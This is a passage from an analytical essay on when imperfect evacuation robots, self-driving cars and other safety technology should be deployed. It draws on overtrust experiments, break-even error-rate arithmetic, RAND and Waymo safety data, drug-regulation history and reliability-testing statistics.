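Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment to reduce this problem. Participants first tour a peaceful university building, where the robot tells them they may go anywhere and use any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two clear navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It first recommends hiding, then tries to lead participants to a distant exit near the gunman, away from closer exits that other people have used to escape. The finding that nearly three in five people followed a robot that had lost its way appears to come from this project. If so, many people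 follow the robot even after hearing that they don't have to, although they know the shooting isn't real. For one group, the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice.

Another objection is that none of these experiments included a lost human guide. People might follow a confused steward in a bright vest just as readily, in which case the cause would be a general deference to anyone or anything that looks official. But people who follow a robot to a blocked exit are at risk whatever their reason for following it.

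Nobody knows how many people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. It could be most of them, and developers have little evidence for assuming that people would spot the robot's mistakes.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that right directions reduce a follower's risk of death by G, and wrong directions increase it by L. If the robot is wrong in a share e of emergencies, it reduces a follower's risk on average by

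(1 − e)G − eL

which is positive only when e is less than G/(G + L). Above that error rate, the robot is worse than no robot.

Suppose G is 1 percentage point, which would cut the risk of death from 4% to 3%, and L is 10 points, because people who reach a blocked exit may have to turn back through thicker smoke. The limit on the error rate is then 1/11, or about 9%. A robot that was right nine times out of ten would exceed that limit and cause slightly more deaths than it prevented.

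The limit is higher if people recognise and refuse some wrong directions. If they refuse 80%, each wrong direction adds an average of 2 points of risk instead of 10, and the limit rises to 33%. The table shows how the limit changes with the risk added by a wrong direction, when a right one always reduces risk by 1 point.

| Extra risk from following a wrong direction | Nobody refuses | People refuse half of wrong directions | People refuse 80% of wrong directions |
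|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 points | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 30 points | 3% | 6% | 14% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real values of G and L would depend on the building, the fire and the people in it. But the formula shows that a robot has to be more accurate where the baseline is already good. If clear signs and trained wardens leave the robot only a tenth of a point to gain, and a wrong direction still loses 10 points, the limit falls to about 1%.

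Refusals raise the limit only if people refuse wrong directions more often than right ones. If people refuse 80% of both, the robot's benefit and harm each fall by 80%, and the limit stays at 9%. General distrust therefore shrinks the robot's overall effect but doesn't change whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, both exits were out of sight and equally far away, so participants could not judge which direction was better. The 88% who ignored a faulty robot when a crowd ran the other way would presumably have ignored it even if it had chosen the correct exit. Their distrust would help only if a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room is also more likely to choose a bad exit. That is plausible for some faults, such as a wrong map, but not for others, such as a sensor that fails only in smoke.

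The dark room is a better test of selective refusal because people could see that something was wrong. At least four of the six volunteers still did not leave by the safe route. If a third of people refuse wrong directions, and a wrong direction results in a loss of 10 points, the limit is about 13%, not much higher than if nobody refused. Six people are far too few to settle the matter, and many wrong directions would be harder to recognise than a dark room full of furniture.

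### When everyone is misled together

An average does not show how deaths are distributed across fires. Suppose 450 people follow a robot with an error rate of 5%, and the gain and loss are again 1 point and 10 points. When the robot is right, it saves 4.5 lives on average. When it is wrong, it causes 45 more deaths, because it sends everyone the same way. Over 20 fires, it would typically be right in 19, saving about 85 people, and wrong in one, killing 45. The net saving is about 40 lives, or two per fire.

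If the robot had an independent 5% chance of misdirecting each person, the average would be the same. But each fire would involve about 22 misdirected people and two or three extra deaths, with no single disaster. A wrong map instead causes many errors in the same fire. Adding more robots doesn't help if they all use the same map, and a software fault could affect every building that has the same model.

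Many people can also make the same mistake at once without a robot. The loudspeaker announcements in 2001 that told people to return to their desks misled many of them, and a crowd that heads for the main entrance can create a deadly choke point. A robot that sent some people to another exit might prevent that choke point. Evaluations should therefore compare robots with the group failures that already happen, not with an imaginary crowd in which everyone chooses an exit independently.

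Failures that cluster in a few fires are harder to detect, which matters even to somebody who cares only about the expected number of deaths. With a 5% error rate, there is a 60% chance that the first ten fires will include no failure. The robot would then seem to have saved about 45 people and harmed nobody. A robot with a 10% error rate would cause more deaths than it prevented on average, but it would still have a 35% chance of the same record. So after ten fires without a failure, nobody could tell whether a robot that had not been shown to be safe was above or below the 9% limit.

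The 5% error rate could mean that the robot has a 5% chance of going wrong in any fire, or that it has a wrong map in 5% of buildings and always goes wrong there. The second problem would be much easier to fix, because annual checks could find most of the wrong maps. Until a check finds the error, however, people in that building would have a robot that goes wrong in every fire.

A robot could reduce the danger by stopping when it detects signs of a fault. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise their own errors and warn people not to rely on the robot. A robot could do this if its camera failed, but if its map was outdated, it would have no sign that anything was wrong. Warnings may not be enough, since some of the volunteers in 2016 followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

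### Harm without a wrong direction

Wagner also lists ways in which a robot could make an evacuation worse without misdirecting anyone. He presents them as possibilities, not findings.

People might wait for the robot, or for some sign of it, before leaving. Suppose this delay adds half a point to everyone's risk. With the same gain of 1 point and loss of 10, the highest acceptable error rate for a robot that everyone follows falls from 9% to 4.5%. If only half the occupants follow it, the delay cancels the whole benefit, even if the robot is never wrong.

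There is little evidence about how long people would wait. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues found that the time before people began to evacuate did not differ between their conditions, but that doesn't show whether people would have left sooner without a robot. In the virtual experiment on explanations, a long message from the robot added about seven seconds to the evacuation compared with a short one, and persuaded no more people to follow.

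A faulty robot could also be better than no robot. Many people ignore fire alarms, and Wagner thinks a robot might save time mainly by getting them to move at all. If it made people leave a minute earlier, that might outweigh an occasional inefficient route.

Robots can also get in the way. Wagner notes that people may deliberately block or mob one, even during an evacuation, as researchers have seen children do in ordinary settings. If a group of teenagers surrounds a robot in a corridor, it becomes an obstacle for everyone behind them.

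First responders might also come to overtrust the robots. If they believe a robot is already leading people out, they may feel less urgency about going in themselves. The information a robot sends could also mislead them, even if every image is accurate. In Wagner's example, a camera searching for injured people draws attention away from the fire.

Building owners could make a similar mistake by holding fewer drills or training fewer wardens once they have a robot. Suppose the wardens would have saved two people in a fire and the robot saves one. If the robot replaces the wardens, one more person dies, even though the robot worked perfectly. An owner who keeps the wardens avoids that loss, but the robot can then save only people the wardens would have missed, so it must make fewer errors to do more good than harm.

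## When is an imperfect robot better than none?

Keeping a robot out of a building can also lead to deaths. If a robot would have cut the deaths in a fire from four to three, one more person dies in every such fire that breaks out while the developer is still testing. The public and regulators may demand more proof than is good for the people they want to protect, because they would hear about Ruth, who died because she followed a robot, but can't identify the person who died for lack of one.

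### Murphy's argument from disasters

Robin Murphy, who has taken robots to many disasters, thinks it is unethical not to use existing ones. In *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015), a post for the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), she compares fears about futuristic AI to discovering penicillin and then setting up endless committees because bacteria might become resistant a century later.

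One of Murphy's main reasons is speed. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, unmanned marine vehicles helped reopen a fishing port in four hours. Divers would have needed two weeks to cover the same area, and none were available for more than six months, by which time the fishing cooperatives would have missed the salmon season. After the 2014 mudslide in Oso, Washington, drones took seven hours to collect geological data that would normally have taken two to four days to get from satellites. Murphy cites a 1977 rule of thumb that each day saved in one phase of a disaster saves ten in the next. Over three further phases, one day saved in the initial response would bring full recovery up to 1,000 days sooner. She acknowledges that social scientists dispute the exact numbers.

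She counted at least 47 disasters in 15 countries in which people had used unmanned systems. CRASAR's *Summary of 47 Known Disaster Robot Deployments 2001-2015* (2015) dates these uses to between 2001 and 2015. She agrees that the robots are imperfect, but says they will not get better at emergency work until professionals have them, because manufacturers will compete to improve them only once there is a market.

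Later research gives her some support. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025), about software that uses drone images to assess damage, notes that responders had flown drones at 16 or more earlier disasters but had apparently never used such software. So nobody knew what problems it would have in practice until a team used it at Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

Exercises could not have revealed all of those problems. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes an exercise in which only 31 of the 320 buildings photographed had any damage, none of it from a disaster. That made it a poor test of whether the software recognises damage, though it was a good test of how images get from the drone to the people making decisions. An evacuation drill has a similar weakness, because the robot never has to find its way through real smoke and heat.

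However, the count of 47 disasters in which people used robots doesn't measure how often the robots helped. Most of the machines are also tools for trained crews, and Murphy likens them to fire trucks and ambulances. According to *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025), human operators still choose where disaster robots start, guide them over dangerous ground and interpret what they find. An operator who sees something wrong can stop the robot, but an evacuee may not realise there is a problem.

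*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes a case where using an imperfect robot was easy to justify. After a fire at a German chemical plant in 2024, a damaged reactor contained an explosive gas that a shock could set off. Somebody had to open a valve beside the reactor to let in an inert gas, but it was too dangerous for people to go within about 200 metres. The robot team practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot might tip over when it reached for the lever, so they had an extension made for its arm. They then drove the robot to the reactor by remote control and opened the valve, which a member of the plant's crisis team helped them identify.

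The alternative was to leave the gas where it was, and the team had rehearsed the task. The team did not use its own navigation software, partly because it could not set up the Wi-Fi link the software needed. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also warn that research software is often less reliable than commercial software, which matters when a failure could hurt bystanders. An evacuation robot, by contrast, would have to rely on its software around the public, in a building that already has exit signs and alarms.

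Penicillin is a poor analogy for an untested robot because researchers had cured infected mice with it, and then treated patients, before companies mass-produced it. The analogy is a good reply to people who would hold back a useful tool because of a remote fear, but not to people who want to know whether the tool works.

Murphy would probably accept that distinction, since she objects to unrealistic testing as well as unnecessary delay. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), she warns against assuming that AI will "just learn" rescue work, and says researchers who don't do fieldwork can easily build a system that "doesn't really work". She also criticises test sites that use plywood to imitate the last disaster, because plywood behaves very differently from rubble.

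### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying self-driving cars comes from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the model behind it in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user first assumes how much Americans would drive without automated cars and how safe ordinary cars would become. The user then chooses when automated cars arrive, how fast they spread, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, whether older ones can be upgraded and whether they lead people to drive more. The model does not predict any of these inputs, but uses them to calculate how many people would die each year with and without automated cars.

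If the total amount of driving stays the same, the number of lives saved in a year is roughly

D × s × r

where D is the number of road deaths without automated cars, s is the share of miles they drive and r is how much lower their death rate is. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of all miles save 37 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes after the cars have both improved and spread.

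RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare three rules, which allow automated cars onto the market once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Across 500 scenarios, the 10% rule saved more lives in the short term in most cases. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example:

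| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from release until they drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Much of the rest of the gain comes from starting to replace ordinary cars 20 years earlier, because replacing them takes decades. A delay can therefore lead to far more deaths than the first cars would prevent. If it pushes the whole schedule back by a year, the additional deaths by 2070 are those the cars would have prevented in the final year, when they are safest and most common.

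The same would apply to evacuation robots if building owners bought them gradually. Delaying deployment by a year for testing might do little harm in the first year but a lot by the time most large buildings would have had a robot. However, owners might buy a proven robot more quickly, as RAND's example assumes drivers would with nearly perfect cars.

RAND's results also depend on the assumption that autonomous cars improve faster when they are widely used. Groves says in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) that developers can learn from early deployment while the cars are saving lives. If the cars could improve just as fast without widespread use, waiting might lead to few or no extra deaths, but RAND considered that implausible.

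All three rules depend on knowing how safe the cars are, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given threshold. If there is already convincing evidence that a car is 10% safer, RAND's results are a good argument against keeping it off the road until it is 90% safer. They do not support releasing a car that might be 10% safer or 50% more dangerous. They also strengthen the case for a robot with a measured 2% failure rate that does better than the baseline, but not for a newer robot that nobody has run in smoke.

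Kalra had gone further in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), suggesting that even cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers might save more lives overall if putting them on the road improved them quickly enough. That would mean accepting extra deaths now to save people later, and those at risk would include pedestrians who had never agreed to it. It would also require a good estimate of how dangerous the cars are, because a small safety gap might close within a year, while a large one could cause more deaths than the cars ever prevented.

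She also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. By 2017 she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Companies have made much bolder claims about lives saved. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) describes how, after a fatal crash in California, Tesla announced that about 900,000 fewer people would die each year if its cars' safety level applied worldwide. That figure assumes that the cars' safety record is due entirely to their technology and not to other factors, such as their age or where people drive them. Axios' *Why driverless cars could save far fewer lives than expected* (2018) similarly criticizes the claim that human error is a factor in 94% of crashes. The number comes from a 2008 government study that did not consider automated cars, and removing human errors does not help if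 a computer makes others.

### The robotaxi record since then

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other cities. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of street, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a separate analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

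| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | Human drivers in the same places, 222 billion miles |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to police |

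The two analyses agree closely on injuries, although they cover different periods and use different methods. They are not fully independent, because both use crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. IIHS had to judge which minor crashes a human driver would have reported, and 64 driverless crashes remained after it did so. It found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

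Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models. This comparison addresses the possible objection that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car.

Nobody has yet shown that driverless cars reduce deaths. Human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles nationally, so they would have had roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would prove little. Koopman criticises the industry for claiming success before it has enough data on fatal crashes, and points out that any software update could make an old record a poor guide to future safety.

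Driverless cars have spread much more slowly than in RAND's early-release example, and Waymo's total mileage is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But the cars became safe much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles. The latest figure is 82%.

Waymo seems to have achieved most of its safety advantage before its cars were in widespread use, which RAND thought implausible. The comparison is rough, because Waymo has since entered new cities, and if their streets are harder, its cars may have improved even though the percentage stayed steady. The company had also spent more than a decade on development before the public launch. Still, its record weakens the claim that developers need mass deployment to make a machine much safer than people. RAND also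 argued that a late start delays the benefits because new cars take decades to spread, and Waymo's record doesn't affect that argument.

Waymo cites the RAND study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection. But it says it also assesses each new version against fixed criteria before release and makes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are acceptably safe. Crash data collected after release serve as a check. Waymo therefore better illustrates releasing an imperfect system with evidence of its safety than releasing an untested one.

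Other companies also can't use Waymo's record to show that their own cars are safe. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because the others don't publish their driverless mileage. An evacuation robot would have even less in common with Waymo's cars, and emergencies would yield data far more slowly than daily taxi trips.

### Lessons from delayed drugs

The debate about delay is older in medicine. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients lost more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, since new drugs had become rarer in other countries too.

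Critics of drug regulators also argue that regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. A regulator who approves a deadly drug faces grieving families and hostile politicians, while one who delays a good drug may be responsible for as many deaths, but the families seldom know that the delay was to blame. A regulator of emergency robots would have the same incentive.

The usual reply is thalidomide, which a West German company began selling as a sedative in 1957. Many women took it during pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market by refusing to approve it without more safety data.

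A less famous example is closer to the problem with robots. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) tested two of the drugs against a placebo and found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

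Doctors had not noticed this in ordinary practice because some heart-attack survivors die anyway, and nobody could tell which deaths the drugs had caused. Some people would also die in fires without a robot, so a robot could more than double the death rate without anyone realising unless somebody compared similar buildings with and without one.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible harm even when the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein argues that this rule gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry risks. Banning a drug may prevent side effects but leave people to die of the disease, so the principle forbids both the drug and the ban. He thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore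 others, especially those they already live with.

This is a good objection to one sentence of Wagner's principle, which says it is better to have no evacuation robots than ones that "may increase the risk" to evacuees. Having no robots may also increase the risk, compared with having good ones. The sentence implies that evacuations without robots are safe, although Wagner's own examples from the World Trade Center show how badly they can go.

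Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids both deploying a robot and withholding it is weaker against a rule that developers must provide evidence first. That rule forbids only deployment, and only until the developer meets a stated standard. The developer is also usually best able to run the tests, and may have little reason to pay for them if it can sell the robot anyway. But the standard must be one that a good robot could meet in a reasonable time. Sunstein's objection applies in full to a rule of "no harm ever", which no robot could meet.

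Deaths are permanent whether a bad robot causes them or a good robot would have prevented them. This weakens another reply, that a delay is reversible because an owner can always install the robot next year. The decision should depend on how likely the robot is to be good, how many lives it would save or take, and how long it would take to find out whether it is good.

### A five-year example

Suppose a new robot has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it saves 10 lives a year across all the buildings that use it. There is a 20% chance that it is bad and costs 30 lives a year. The owners are planning for five years and have three options:

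- They deploy the robot and never find out whether it is good. On average it saves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 lives a year, or 10 over five years.
- They test it for a year, which reveals whether it is good, and deploy it only if it is. It then has four years to save lives, for an average of 0.8 × 40 = 32.
- They deploy it at once, find out within a year whether it is good, and withdraw it if it is bad. A good robot saves 50 lives and a bad one costs 30, for an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 34.

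The table also shows the results if the chance that the robot is good falls to 70%.

| | 80% chance it is good | 70% chance it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy and never find out | 10 | −10 |
| Test for a year first | 32 | 28 |
| Deploy at once, withdraw after a year if bad | 34 | 26 |

At 80%, deploying the robot without learning is better than never deploying it, which saves nobody. This is the strongest case for the view that an imperfect robot is better than none, but both ways of learning save more than three times as many lives. At 70%, deploying without learning causes more deaths than it prevents, and testing first becomes the best option.

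Testing first and deploying at once but withdrawing a bad robot later differ only in the first year. After that, under either policy, only a good robot is in use. Deploying at once is therefore better if and only if the robot would, on average, prevent more deaths than it causes in that first year. With these numbers, the chance that it is good must exceed 75%.

The example favours immediate deployment because it assumes that a year of use reveals a bad robot and that owners then remove it. At 80%, each extra year that a bad robot stays in use lowers the average number of lives saved by 6. If owners took two years to remove it, deploying at once would save 28 lives, fewer than the 32 saved by testing first. The two options save the same number of lives if removal takes 16 months.

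The example also favours testing because it assumes that a year of tests is always accurate. Suppose instead that the tests miss half of all bad robots, and that owners need a year of use to notice and withdraw the ones that pass. Testing first then saves 29 lives on average, while deploying at once saves 34. Murphy's argument is strongest in cases like this, where real emergencies reveal faults that exercises cannot. But if owners never notice the bad robots that pass the tests, testing first saves 20 lives on average, and deploying without any tests saves 10.

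### Noticing and withdrawing a bad robot

Driverless taxis show that putting robots into use can reveal faults, but that the first fix may not work. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Waymo identified a software problem that could make its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while children might still be crossing. The company issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported more incidents after an earlier software update meant to fix the problem.

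Withdrawal can also happen quickly when the harm is obvious. Futurism's *Wreck Less* reports that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collapsed after one of its cars trapped a woman underneath and dragged her. But one dramatic injury does not show whether a fleet causes more harm than human drivers do, so the public might force out a good robot after a similar accident. If owners wrongly withdrew a quarter of good robots after the first year, the average for deploying immediately would fall from 34 to 26. The public could force out tested robots too, but their owners would at least have evidence to defend them.

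Even for robotaxis, IIHS says the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Evacuation robots would need a better one, because a robot might be installed for decades before its first fire. Somebody would have to collect logs from every building with the same model, investigate each evacuation and compare the results with those of similar buildings without robots. They would also need the power to switch off every robot of that model if the results were bad. Without this, owners who say they will deploy now and withdraw later may have no way to find out whether they should withdraw.

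Removing a robot does not always restore the earlier level of safety, either. An owner who dismissed the fire wardens after installing the robot would have to hire and train new ones. Until then, the building would be less safe than it was before the robot arrived.

The 80% is the hardest number in the example to justify. For a system whose safety hasn't been demonstrated, it is a guess, often by a developer with money or years of work at stake. An honest developer could easily say 80% when the truth is 70%, which is enough to make immediate deployment the wrong choice. Owners would need some test results to judge whether they could safely skip the remaining tests.

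## How many successful trials would show that a robot is safe enough?

A perfect test record never proves that a robot cannot fail, because a robot that seldom fails can easily pass every trial. A robot that fails in one emergency in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A perfect record does make high failure rates implausible, and with more trials it makes lower rates implausible too.

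### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, so one result tells you nothing about the next. The robot passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, testers rule out every value of p that would have given a perfect record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

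p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the robot fails k times, testers add up the chances of k or fewer failures and find the value of p that makes the sum 5%. The table shows how many trials they need in total.

| Highest failure rate still plausible | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
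|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 26 | 42 | 56 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

One failure increases the number of trials needed by almost 60%. The same calculation applies to people's behavior. All 26 volunteers in the main 2016 smoke experiment followed the robot, but up to 11% of such volunteers might still refuse.

The number of trials needed depends on the acceptable failure rate. If the break-even rate is 9%, 32 trials without a failure would show that the robot's rate is lower. In a building with good signs and trained wardens, where the limit might be 1%, it would take about 300. Even then, the robot might do only slightly more good than harm.

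The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. It does not mean that a robot with that record has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. If a company tested 100 designs that all failed 1% of the time, about five would pass, even though the test was supposed to exclude all 100.

Testers also have to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 299, see one failure and decide to carry on to 473. This gives a robot with a 1% failure rate a second way to pass, and raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer instead ignores each failure and starts counting again, the same robot will take about 1,900 trials on average to succeed 299 times in a row.

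A test that allows no failures can also reject good robots. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Planning 473 trials and allowing one failure reduces its chance of rejection to 8%, without making it easier for a robot with a 1% failure rate to pass.

### Failures per emergency and failures per hour

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend using a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they recommend the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is needed.

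An evacuation robot is more like the reactor shutdown. Suppose one stands in a lobby for ten years, and in the only fire during that time, the robot leads people to a blocked exit. It has failed in every emergency it faced, even though one failure in 87,600 hours sounds excellent.

The expected number of failures depends on how often emergencies happen. If 10,000 buildings each have a fire every 50 years, there will be 200 fires a year. Robots with a 1% probability of failure on demand would fail in about two of them.

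Measuring failures per emergency also makes testing much faster, because testers can stage emergencies far more often than real ones occur. At four drills per working day, 299 drills would take one robot about 15 weeks, and 2,995 would take about three years.

A false activation, such as ordering everyone out when there is no fire, can happen at any time while the robot is waiting, so it should be measured as a rate over time. To show that a robot causes fewer than one false evacuation per century, a developer would need about 300 years of waiting without one, which 100 robots could complete in three years. Developers should report this rate alongside the rate of missed fires, because a robot that raises the alarm more readily usually misses fewer fires but has more false activations.

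### Driving to safety

Testing is much harder for cars, because they are in use all the time and deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to the American road death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

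Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. The table gives the distances needed for 95% confidence and the time the same fleet of 100 cars would take to drive them. The last column assumes that the cars are 20% better than human drivers and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

| Event counted | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | To show a rate lower than human drivers' |
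|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone. RAND points out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting that many cars on the road would amount to deploying them before anyone had demonstrated their safety.

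Waymo has almost reached that distance, with 271 million driverless miles, as Loupia reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Even with no deaths, that would fall just short of the bound. The national average is also an imperfect comparison because it includes motorcycles, as well as roads that Waymo's cars don't use.

### Ultra-high reliability

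Some systems must be far more reliable than a car. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

If someone starts with no opinion about a system and it runs for t hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the system would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

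Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

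Fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found first, and each later one takes longer to find. In one set of test data from Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold when the testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that each would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years to reach the aviation target.

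They describe one exception, a system that receives only one input a month. If testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They warn that such systems are rare and that checking whether each answer is right may take much longer.

An evacuation drill takes far longer than a tenth of a second, but a target of 1% is far easier to demonstrate than one in a billion, so the 1993 results do not excuse the developer of an evacuation robot from running the trials. They are a more serious obstacle for software that decides many times a second whether to brake a car or take control of an aircraft, because even a tiny chance of a false activation per decision adds up. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises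 that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Using prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a robot before the trials begin. With Bayesian statistics, they can use that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as results come in. But nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

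*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to address this question. The assessor needs to state only a few beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the system meets its engineering goal. Of all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

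With no failures in n trials, the lowest possible confidence that the failure rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε (epsilon) is the engineering goal, which must be stricter than p, and θ (theta) is the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that the system meets that goal. The formula compares two possibilities: that the system only just meets its goal, and that it is only just worse than the claim.

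For a robot that must fail less than 1% of the time and whose developer aimed for 0.1%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Confidence before the trials that the robot meets its 0.1% goal | Perfect trials needed for 95% confidence in 1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

A developer with strong prior evidence needs 83 trials instead of 299, but one whose evidence gives only even odds of meeting the goal needs slightly more than 299. Prior confidence has a similar effect for cars. Zhao and colleagues assume a goal of 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers cause. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The ordinary bound is 275 million miles.

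The 90% confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest these because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A developer's track record is weaker evidence. If all ten of a company's earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not.

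One failure can erase the advantage of strong prior evidence. In the robot example, suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the robot meets its goal, and believes that no such robot can have a failure rate below one in 100,000. One failure raises the number of trials required from 83 to 764, compared with 473 under the ordinary bound. The increase is so large because the method allows for the possibility that a robot meeting its goal would almost never fail, in which case one failure is strong evidence that the robot has missed the goal.

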